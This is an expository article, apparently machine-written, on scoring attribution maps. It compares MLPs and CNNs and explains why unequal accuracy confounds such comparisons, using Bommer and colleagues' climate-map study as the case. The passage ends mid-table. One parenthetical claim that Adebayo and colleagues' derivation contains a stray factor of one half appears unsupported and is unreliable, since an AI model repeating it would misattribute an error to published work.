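# Comparing Explanation Quality Between Multilayer Perceptrons and Convolutional Networks When Accuracy Differs

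## Two kinds of network and how their explanations are scored

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of several classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose coefficients (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. A trained network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it put a particular image in a particular class. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to find those reasons. For images, they usually produce an attribution map, which gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a number for its importance to one prediction.

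Different XAI methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and looking at them does not show which is right. Researchers have therefore devised explanation scores, which a computer can calculate without human judges and which each rate maps on one property. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and merged the metrics they found into 41 groups. The scores are mainly used to choose between explanation methods, but they can also be used to compare networks. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied five scores to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN) trained on the same climate maps. Whether a gap between two networks' scores reflects their architectures depends on what goes into the scores.

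### One image through two networks

Take an image of nine pixels that shows a bright vertical line on a dark background:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An MLP is a network of fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Its first layer accepts a list, so the software flattens the image row by row into (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Each unit in that layer has nine weights of its own. It multiplies each entry by the corresponding weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Later layers process the outputs of earlier ones in the same way, and the last layer returns one score per class.

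Flattening keeps every pixel value but discards the information about which pixels are neighbours. The three bright pixels touch in the image but sit at places 2, 5 and 8 of the list. If the pixels of every training and test image were shuffled in the same way, an MLP could learn the task just as well, because nothing in its structure depends on the order of the list. An MLP can still learn from the examples that places 2 and 5 tend to be bright together, but its architecture doesn't encode that they are neighbours.

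A CNN keeps the image as a grid and slides small filters across it. Suppose one filter covers a 2 × 2 patch, with weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right. On the top left patch of the image, the products add up to 2, because the bright pixels fall under the positive weights. One step to the right, they fall under the negative weights and the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The lower two patches give the same results, so the output is a smaller grid with 2s on the left, which mark the left edge of the line, and 0s on the right.

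If the line moves one column to the right, the same four weights produce the same 2s, one column further along. In the MLP, the shifted line enters at places 3, 6 and 9, which have different weights that training must fit separately. The CNN also uses fewer weights, and this difference grows with the size of the image. In the climate study, each first-layer unit of the MLP has a weight for each of 13,680 grid points, while a CNN filter has 36 weights. A practical CNN applies many filters side by side, reduces their output by pooling (for example, keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block) and ends with at least one fully connected layer. Its final stage is therefore much like an MLP, and the two architectures differ in the layers before it.

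### From a prediction to a map

Write $f(x)$ for the network's score for the class under study, $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$, and $\Phi(x)$ for the attribution map. The simplest map is the gradient,

$$\Phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the class score changes as pixel $i$ changes a little. Input times gradient multiplies that number by the pixel's value, $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and so moves from sensitivity towards contribution. A model with two pixels makes the difference plain. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the image is (0, 2), the gradient map is (3, 1) and the input-times-gradient map is (0, 2). The pixel to which the model is most sensitive gets no importance at all on the second map, because its value happens to be zero.

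Integrated Gradients deals with a weakness of both. A class score can level off, so that the gradient at the image itself is close to zero even though the pixel did much to bring the score there. The method therefore starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,\bar{x}+t\,x,\qquad \Phi_i(x)=\int_0^1 (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f(z_t)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

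where $z_t$ is the image a fraction $t$ of the way along that line. The values add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. In the two-pixel model an all-zero baseline gives (0, 2) again, but a baseline of (1, 0) gives (−3, 2), so the choice of baseline belongs to the method as much as the formula does. (For a linear model with weights $w$ the result is $w$ times the difference between image and baseline, as the closed form in Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, confirms. The well-known derivation by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, has a stray factor of one half.)

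Gradients of deep networks tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \Phi(x + g_n)$, where each $g_n$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, unit $i$ receives

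$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ already holds. If $j$ holds a relevance of 6 and two units fed it 2 and 1, they get back 4 and 2. Variants of the rule count only positive contributions, or use different rules for different types of layer.

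DeepSHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average change in the class score when that pixel joins a set $S$ of other pixels, with the absent ones held at a reference value:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ pixels. An image of nine pixels already has 256 such sets for each pixel, and the number doubles with every pixel added. DeepSHAP avoids the full count by splitting the network into its components, working out approximate contributions for each and passing them back to the input.

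Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose filters each produce a grid of outputs $A^k$. It weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and computes the map $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, which roughly shows the regions that raise the score. An MLP has no such grids, so a comparison between an MLP and a CNN cannot apply Grad-CAM to both.

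### Five properties, five formulas

Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations, sorts its metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics (*Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, 2025). Bommer and colleagues use the first five groups. Each group contains several metrics, and this section covers the ones they use to compare their two networks.

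Robustness is the degree to which a map stays the same under small changes to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the image within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

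A lower estimate is better because it means the explanation changes less between similar images. In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a network gave a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7308 for its class and an almost identical copy 0.7307, yet the two gradient-based maps differed strikingly. Nobody can check every nearby image, so the computer searches a limited number and reports the worst result, and a longer search can raise the estimate but not lower it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value and use the estimate only to rank methods against each other.

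Faithfulness is the degree to which features marked as important change the model's output when altered. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", takes away the most important pixels first and records how often the predicted class $\hat{c}$ survives:

$$\mathrm{ROAD}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{c}(x_n^{(p)}) = \hat{c}(x_n)\bigr],$$

where $x_n^{(p)}$ is image $n$ without its top $p$ per cent of pixels. Bommer and colleagues raise $p$ to 50 per cent in steps of one and take the area under the resulting curve. A faithful map makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area is better.

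A removed pixel needs some replacement, and the choice matters because the replacement can reveal the image's class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, blacking out the object hides it, but the position of the black patch still reveals the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on the outlines of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for full images. ROAD therefore replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels (one sixth for each direct neighbour, one twelfth for each diagonal one) plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to detect.

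Complexity is how widely a map spreads importance, and a sparse map has low complexity. The Sparseness metric is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute values of the map from smallest to largest, call them $a_{(1)}$ to $a_{(d)}$, and compute

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}(2k-d-1)\,a_{(k)}}{d\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_{(k)}}.$$

Consider this map of six pixels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

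The sorted absolute values are 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, and their multipliers are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5. The numerator is 2 + 9 + 25 = 36, the denominator is 6 × 10 = 60, and the Sparseness is 0.6. A map with six equal values would score 0. A map with a single non-zero pixel would score 5/6, or almost 1 if the map had thousands of pixels. Higher scores count as better because people are assumed to find concentrated maps easier to read, which is the reason *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives for using the same index. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, recommended the index partly because it ignores overall scale, so a map with every value ten times larger still scores 0.6. The index also ignores position, so scattering the three non-zero pixels across the map leaves the score unchanged, even though a reader might find the scattered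 version much harder to interpret.

Localisation does depend on position. It is the degree to which importance falls inside a region chosen in advance, and Top-K measures it as the share of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, $K$, that lie in the region $s$:

$$\mathrm{TopK} = \frac{|K\cap s|}{k}.$$

A higher Top-K score is better. Suppose the region is the left column of the same map and $k$ is 2. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, the top two are the 5 and the −3, and only the 5 lies in the region, so the score is 0.5. If they are ranked by signed value, the top two are the 5 and the 2, which both lie in the region, so the score doubles to 1. Larger regions also tend to score higher because they contain more top pixels by chance. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) corrects for this by dividing the score by the region's share of the image. Here that share is one third, so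 0.5 becomes 1.5, where 1 is the score expected by chance. Top-K also doesn't establish that the network used the chosen region, so a correct map will score badly if the network relied on something else. Some researchers partly address this by building images in which the informative pixels are known in advance.

Randomisation is the degree to which a map changes when the network's weights or the explained class are changed at random. The Model Parameter Randomization Test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced, scrambles weights and compares the maps before and after. As a score over $L$ layers it reads

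$$\mathrm{MPRT} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\rho\bigl(\Phi(x;f),\,\Phi(x;f_l)\bigr),$$

where $f_l$ is the network after randomisation of layer $l$ and $\rho$ is a correlation coefficient. Lower is better, since a map that survives the destruction of the learned weights cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under this treatment, while maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back, hardly moved.

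Here too, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. On a large photograph classifier, Integrated Gradients maps stayed highly correlated with the originals when the researchers compared absolute values, but lost that correlation almost at once when they kept the signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on purpose-built tasks with several objects per image, and Guided Backpropagation passed. A poor result on this metric may therefore reflect the images as well as the method.

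Lower values are better for three of the five scores and higher values for the other two. Bommer and colleagues rescale each score against a map of random numbers so that higher is always better. One network's maps "score higher" than another's when their rescaled scores are higher.

### Model, method and metric

Every explanation score is produced in three steps. A trained model makes a prediction, an explanation method turns the prediction into a map, and a metric turns the map into a number. Changing the model, the method or the metric can change the score. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a map looks odd, a person cannot tell by eye whether the model's reasoning is flawed or the explanation method misrepresents it.

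Training can change a network's explanation score even when the architecture stays the same. Chalasani and colleagues trained the same CNN design on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause as much error as possible. They used Integrated Gradients to explain both networks and the Gini index to measure how sparse the resulting maps were. The adversarially trained network's maps were sparser by 0.081 on average, and the network was only 0.57 percentage points less accurate.

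Architecture can also shape a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is constant in flat areas and changes at edges, so the map looks like an edge detector's output even though the network has learned nothing. A CNN's map may look tidy partly because of this effect, so its tidiness does not prove that the network learned anything sensible.

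The explanation method has its own settings, and these interact with the model. For SmoothGrad, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the map can change with the input no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level halves this limit, and so does switching to a model whose gradients are half as steep, so a better robustness score could come from either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether a map should be robust when the model is not, and their answer depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its instability, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data would rather have it left out.

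The same method name can also refer to different procedures on the two networks. The composite version of LRP applies different rules to convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. On an MLP, which has only fully connected layers, it reduces to a simpler rule, and Bommer and colleagues report it only for the CNN.

Rong and colleagues show how much one detail of the metric, the way removed pixels are filled in, can affect its results. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Two sound tests of the same property should roughly agree. On the same network and with the same eight methods, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.58 with their neighbour-based filling.

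A researcher who compares an MLP with a CNN can keep the images, the metric and most of the explanation method's settings the same. But replacing one network with the other changes both the architecture and everything else that differs after training, most obviously accuracy. If the CNN's maps score higher, the researcher must rule out these other differences before attributing the result to the architecture.

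## Why unequal accuracy can produce a difference in scores

Suppose a CNN's maps score 0.62 on a metric where higher is better, and an MLP's maps score 0.55. The CNN classifies 71 per cent of the test images correctly and the MLP 67 per cent. The CNN has learned the task better, and that alone can change a score, so the difference of 0.07 does not necessarily mean that CNNs are easier to explain.

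### Two paths from architecture to score

A causal diagram makes the problem easier to see. An arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second:

$$\text{architecture}\longrightarrow\text{accuracy}\longrightarrow\text{score}$$

$$\text{architecture}\longrightarrow\text{score}$$

The lower line is the direct path. For example, a convolutional filter produces edge-like maps even when it is untrained. The upper line is the indirect path. Sliding filters suit images, so the CNN learns more than the MLP from the same examples, and what it has learned affects its maps.

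In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) drew a similar diagram, in which training settings such as the optimiser affect the explanation both directly and through the prediction. They applied it to 30,000 small CNNs from an existing collection. To separate the two paths, they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the explanations and checked how much of the settings' influence remained. Some of the influence bypassed the prediction. An ideal explanation would depend only on the prediction, and the gap from this ideal was widest among the most accurate networks. All the networks had the same architecture, so the study supports the structure of the diagram but doesn't show how large either path's effect is when comparing an MLP with a CNN.

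In this section, "accuracy" is shorthand for what the network has learned: which pixels it responds to, how steeply, and with how much confidence. The five scores depend on these properties, and none is calculated from the number of right answers on the test set. Test accuracy is the most convenient sign of these properties, but an incomplete one.

### What a weak network does to each score

A weak network may not have learned to use the labelled object in an image, which lowers its localisation score even if its maps are correct. If its top pixels fell at random and the object covered a tenth of the image, the expected Top-K score would be 0.1, however good the explanation method. *Position* (2024), an essay on the aims of XAI, lists this among the weaknesses of scoring maps against masks, because the mismatch may come from the model's behaviour.

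Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, produced such mismatches on purpose. They trained a CNN to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned one copy to move its Grad-CAM maps into the regions that radiologists had marked and another to move them out. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 0.84 for the original, 0.84 for the first copy and 0.83 for the second. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The hit-rate, the share of images in which the map's top pixel lies inside the marked region, was 0.11 for the original, 0.58 for the first copy and 0.03 for the second. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the differences in hit-rate came from the networks. Because the networks predicted about equally well, these results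 show that matching accuracy can't guarantee a fair localisation score.

Faithfulness metrics often delete features in order of importance and average the fall in the model's output. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write this score as

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the input without its $i$ highest-ranked features and $N$ is the number of features. A network that starts with low confidence has less far to fall. Suppose there are ten classes and deletion eventually brings the probability of the predicted class down to 0.1. A network that starts at 0.95 can lose 0.85, while one that starts at 0.30 can lose only 0.20. If both lose the same fraction of their range at every step, the confident network scores more than four times as high. Edin and colleagues found that the highest reachable score averaged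 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another on the same data. They trace such differences to how many features a model uses and how it combines them, so confidence is only one of several causes.

ROAD can instead give the weak network better scores, because it records only whether the predicted class stays the same. If that class leads narrowly, a few deletions can change the prediction, so the curve falls early and the map appears faithful. Rescaling against a random map, as Bommer and colleagues do, should offset part of this, since random deletions also overturn a narrow lead. But a weak network can also give nearly every image the same class. Almost no deletion then changes its prediction, so its maps score poorly on ROAD.

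A network with nearly constant output can score very well on robustness. Its gradients are close to zero everywhere, so its gradient maps barely change from one image to the next and the Local Lipschitz Estimate is tiny. Small gradients can also lower the estimate for a network that classifies well. If one network's class scores are those of another divided by ten, its gradients and its estimate are a tenth as large, although both networks rank the classes identically. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, found that Grad-CAM maps became more sensitive to small input changes as two CNN designs grew more accurate, so the less accurate versions looked more robust. Rescaling every map to a common range removes the advantage of small gradients and can even reverse it, because dividing a nearly empty map by its tiny maximum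 magnifies the noise.

Low accuracy can shift Complexity scores in either direction. A weak network may respond a little to every part of the input, which lowers its Sparseness, or rely on a single cue such as a watermark, which raises it. A map's faintness alone does not affect its Sparseness, because the Gini index ignores scale.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* interprets the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues as a way to remove confounding influences and isolate the model's own effect on the map. After only a few training steps, the model has little effect to isolate. The network still resembles its randomised copy, and any structure in its maps, such as edges, comes from the image and the architecture and survives randomisation. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stays high, and the explanation method seems to fail the test even if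 it works perfectly well. If both maps are pure noise, however, the correlation is near zero and the method passes.

Low accuracy can therefore raise one score and lower another on the same network. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) took networks that classify the nodes of a graph and scored their explanations at successive stages of training. As accuracy rose, most methods' explanations agreed better with the connections known to matter, but all methods' explanations became less faithful to the network. The researchers think that an undertrained network is closer to linear, which makes its behaviour around any one input easier to capture. Whether accuracy appears to help or harm explanations can thus depend on which of these scores a researcher reports.

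### Accuracy as a mediator

The usual advice to remove a difference that might distort a comparison is sound for a confounder, which influences both the thing under study and the outcome. Suppose one team in a laboratory always uses CNNs and always trains on extra, shifted copies of the images, while another team uses MLPs and never adds such copies. The first team adds the copies as a matter of practice, not because it uses a CNN. If the copies affect the score, giving both networks the same training images brings the comparison closer to the effect of architecture, whichever effect the researcher has in mind.

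Accuracy is different because the architecture itself influences it. It is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome, and holding it fixed removes part of what the architecture does. There are therefore two quantities to estimate:

- The **total effect** is the change in the score when a CNN replaces an MLP and accuracy is free to change with it.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the score when a CNN replaces an MLP and accuracy stays at a fixed level.

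Matching the two networks' accuracies is an attempt to estimate the direct effect. Karimi and colleagues likewise grouped their networks by accuracy and compared each network with others in its own group. If they had used one baseline for all groups, the training setting and the accuracy would have changed together, and their contributions would have been hard to separate.

Adjusting for a mediator can enlarge or reverse an effect, though many researchers expect it to shrink one. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator. Women with more education had a risk 2 percentage points higher in total, and 13 points higher after adjustment for smoking. In the simulation, education reduced smoking and smoking raised the risk, so the adjustment removed a path that had been lowering the difference.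 Smit and colleagues count matching as a form of adjustment, so a comparison of networks with matched accuracy can mislead in the same way if someone reads the result as a total effect.

Someone choosing a system to deploy needs the total effect. A hospital that can deploy the CNN at 71 per cent accuracy does not need to know that its maps would be no better than the MLP's if its accuracy were limited to 67 per cent. The score must still measure something the hospital wants, since a nearly constant classifier can produce stable maps that are useless. The direct effect matters for a claim about architecture itself, such as that convolution makes networks easier to explain. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) gives some reason to expect direct effects between types of model, because it reports that simpler methods gave better interpretations on datasets that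 many methods could model accurately.

### How much of the gap accuracy could explain

In the invented case, the total difference is 0.07 and the accuracy gap is 4 percentage points, or 0.04. Assume that the score changes with accuracy along a straight line, with the same slope $\beta$ for both networks. Then

$$0.62-0.55=\text{direct effect}+\beta\,(0.71-0.67).$$

If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of accuracy (0.005 per percentage point), the accuracy gap explains 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 of the difference in scores and leaves a direct effect of 0.05. With a slope of 1.75, the gap would explain the whole difference.

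| Slope | Part explained by accuracy | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1.75 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.084 | −0.014 |

If the slope is negative, the observed difference in scores understates the CNN's advantage at equal accuracy. If the slope is above 1.75, the MLP would have the better maps at equal accuracy, which is the opposite of the original conclusion.

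Slopes that steep have been observed. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) trained models of varying accuracy on simulated tabular data and checked whether SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, recovered the direction in which each feature affected the outcome. A rise of 0.05 in accuracy went with a rise of 0.104 in their alignment score, a slope of about 2.1. The score measures agreement with the data rather than faithfulness to the model, and the data were not images, so the slope can't be carried over to the CNN and the MLP. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a 4-point gap in accuracy is harmless.

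The break-even slope is the score difference divided by the accuracy gap, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing the true slope. If the accuracy gap were only 1 point, the slope would have to be 7 for accuracy to explain the same 0.07 difference. The researcher has to estimate the true slope from other networks, ideally ones that share an architecture but differ in accuracy. A line through just the CNN and the MLP would always attribute the whole difference to accuracy, because its slope is the break-even slope, here 1.75.

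The assumption of a common slope also needs checking. Suppose the CNN's score rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy, while the MLP's score does not change. At 71 per cent accuracy, the scores are 0.62 and 0.55, so the direct effect is 0.07. At 67 per cent, the CNN's score drops to 0.58 and the direct effect is 0.03. Both figures are correct, because the direct effect depends on the accuracy at which the networks are compared. A study that matches its networks on accuracy should therefore report the accuracy it used.

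### How matching can create a difference

Matching accuracy can distort the comparison even for a researcher who wants the direct effect. Bringing an MLP up to a CNN's accuracy, or a CNN down to an MLP's, requires changing something else about the training, and that change may affect the score.

In another invented example, an MLP reaches 66 per cent accuracy and a CNN 70, and training on shifted copies of the images adds 4 points to either. The shifted copies also raise the explanation score by 0.06, while architecture and accuracy have no effect on it. A laboratory trains many networks of both kinds, half of each with the shifted copies. On average, the MLPs and CNNs score the same, as they should. If the laboratory then keeps only the networks at 70 per cent, it is left with MLPs trained with the shifted copies and CNNs trained without them, and the MLPs score 0.06 higher.

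Accuracy is a collider here, meaning that architecture and training recipe both affect it. The two were unrelated across all the networks, but they become correlated when networks are selected by accuracy. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* describes the same structure in health research, where the exposure under study and a separate risk factor can both influence who enters the dataset. Smit and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be in any direction and can add to the error from blocking the mediated path.

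Researchers who match the networks' accuracy should keep track of how they did it. If the training recipes differ, they need to adjust for that difference as well, or match the accuracies in a second way. For example, they could train the MLP on more images in one pair and give the CNN fewer layers in another. If the score difference is about the same in both pairs, neither change is likely to be its main cause.

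Matching networks on accuracy may also leave part of the indirect path open. Smit and colleagues note that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator only partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Test accuracy is a consequence of what a network has learned, and two networks with 70 per cent accuracy may have learned different things or produce different confidence levels.

### Faithfulness to a model that is wrong

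A serious objection, at least for faithfulness, is that an explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, however accurate the network is. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) calls this principle model relativism. The quality of an explanation depends on the model it explains, so a fixed correct answer for each input is the wrong standard.

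Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, apply the same idea in practice. They score explanations against the features that influence the model's prediction, not those that determine the true label. To find the true importance of a part $S_j$ of the input, such as a bird's wings, they remove it and measure the change in the model's output, $g_j = f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$. One of their models was poor, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63. They argue that this is not a problem, because the importance of each part is well defined whatever the model's accuracy.

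They are right about the definition, and for their own purpose, which is to rank explanation methods on a given model, it is most of what they need. A comparison between two models needs something more: equally faithful explanations must receive equal scores. Edin and colleagues show with two linear models that they may not. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

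$$f_2 = 0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

For a linear model, the exact contribution of each input is its weight times its value, so both explanations can be perfect. Deleting inputs in order of importance lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. It lowers the output of $f_2$ by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. $f_2$ scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs, even though neither explanation has any errors.

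The two models have the same architecture and differ only in their trained weights. Low accuracy can also make an explanation method's small errors matter more. Suppose the method can misjudge each feature's importance by up to 0.03. If a confident network's two main features have true importances of 0.50 and 0.10, the method will always rank them correctly. If a less confident network's features have importances of 0.05 and 0.01, the method may rank them in the wrong order. Accuracy can therefore affect a faithfulness score even though it isn't part of the definition of faithfulness.

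## A comparison of an MLP and a CNN on climate maps

Bommer and colleagues compared an MLP and a CNN on one dataset, using the same five scores for both. They posted the study as a preprint in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024, so it is an early example and its networks are small. They mainly wanted to help climate researchers choose an explanation method. In a second experiment, they compared the networks to find out whether the best choice depends on the architecture.

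### The task and the data

Each network receives a world map of one year's average air temperature and predicts which decade the map comes from. The maps come from the climate model CESM1, which simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times. All 40 runs had the same external influences on the climate but started from slightly different states of the atmosphere. They therefore share a warming trend but differ in their natural fluctuations, and a network has to detect signs of warming that stand out from those fluctuations.

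Each run covers 161 years, which gives 6,440 maps in total, each with 144 × 95 = 13,680 grid points. The researchers held out 8 whole runs (1,288 maps) as the test set and split the remaining maps into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation. At each grid point, they subtracted the average temperature of the training maps and divided by the standard deviation, so a value of zero means that the temperature there equalled the training average.

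The networks return a probability $y_i$ for each of 20 decades. To get a single year, the researchers weight the central year of each decade, $\bar{Y}_i$, by its probability:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{20} y_i\,\bar{Y}_i .$$

If a network gives the 2030s a probability of 0.6 and the 2040s 0.4, the estimated year is 0.6 × 2035 + 0.4 × 2045 = 2039. The researchers used this estimate to measure performance, not to train the networks.

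The task comes from Labe and Barnes (2021), who trained an MLP on it and used LRP to find the regions that influenced the network's predictions. One was the North Atlantic, where the simulations contain a patch of cooling. Bommer and colleagues chose this region for their localisation score.

### The two networks

The MLP's hidden layers follow Labe and Barnes, and Bommer and colleagues don't list them. The CNN has four stages:

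1. A convolutional layer slides 6 × 6 filters across the map, two grid points at a time.
2. A pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.
3. A fully connected layer combines the results, with a penalty on large weights.
4. An output layer turns the class scores into 20 probabilities.

This CNN has only one convolutional layer, while image classifiers often have dozens. After the pooling stage it works like an MLP, so the two networks are fairly similar, and the results may not carry over to deeper CNNs. The researchers kept most training settings similar but gave the CNN its own learning rate, so the networks also differ slightly in how they were trained.

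### The explanation methods and the LRP composite rule

Bommer and colleagues applied nine explanation methods to the MLP and ten to the CNN. Four of these (gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad) are sensitivity methods, which measure how the output responds to a small change at each grid point. NoiseGrad averages the gradient maps of 20 copies of the network, each with random noise in its weights. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input. The researchers limited the noise in the weights so that it would reduce the network's accuracy by at most 5 per cent.

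The other methods, which Bommer and colleagues call salience methods, estimate how much each grid point contributed to the output. They are input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and three versions of LRP. Most of them multiply by the input in some way, so on these standardised maps they give no importance to a place with its usual temperature, however sensitive the network is to the temperature there.

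LRP-z counts both positive and negative contributions, while LRP-α-β, with the settings in this study, counts only the positive ones, so its map omits evidence against the predicted decade. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2, 1 and −1, LRP-z divides each contribution by their sum, 2, and multiplies by 6, which gives 6, 3 and −3. LRP-α-β divides only the positive contributions by their sum, 3, and multiplies by 6, which gives 4, 2 and 0.

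On an MLP, LRP-composite reduces to the simpler rule LRP-z, so Bommer and colleagues leave the composite out of the MLP's results.

Running LRP-composite on both networks would mean comparing maps made by different rules, so any difference in score would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the network. Comparing each network's best method has a similar flaw, because the CNN has one more candidate, LRP-composite, which had the highest robustness score of all methods on that network. Using LRP-z on both networks avoids both problems.

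### Scoring against a random map

The researchers drew 50 explanation maps at random for each method and network, scored them and averaged the results. To put the raw scores on one scale, they borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting:

$$S=\frac{q-q_r}{q^*-q_r},$$

where $q$ is the method's raw score, $q_r$ the score of a map of random numbers and $q^*$ the perfect score. A perfect method gets 1, a method no better than the random map gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. For metrics with a perfect score of 0, such as the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the formula becomes $S = 1-q/q_r$. For metrics with a perfect score of 1, such as Sparseness, it is $S=(q-q_r)/(1-q_r)$.

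The random map is meant to be a bad explanation, so its design depends on the metric. For robustness, the researchers draw new random numbers for every altered input, which makes the map as unstable as possible. For randomisation, they keep the same random map while they scramble the network's weights, because a map that never changes is the worst result on that test.

The skill score can make large differences look small. If the random map has a Local Lipschitz Estimate of 100, a method with an estimate of 15 gets a skill of 0.85 and a method with an estimate of 7 gets 0.93, although the first method's maps change about twice as much as the second's.

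### Results for the five properties

Bommer and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods behave similarly on both networks in faithfulness and randomisation, but that robustness, complexity and localisation depend on the architecture. The table gives their main results as skill scores.

| Property and metric | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Salience methods best, up to 0.6; LRP-α-β at most 0.42 | Salience methods best, except LRP-composite, LRP-α-β and DeepSHAP |
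| Randomisation (Model Parameter Randomization Test) | 0.58 to 0.99; sensitivity methods best | Sensitivity methods best |
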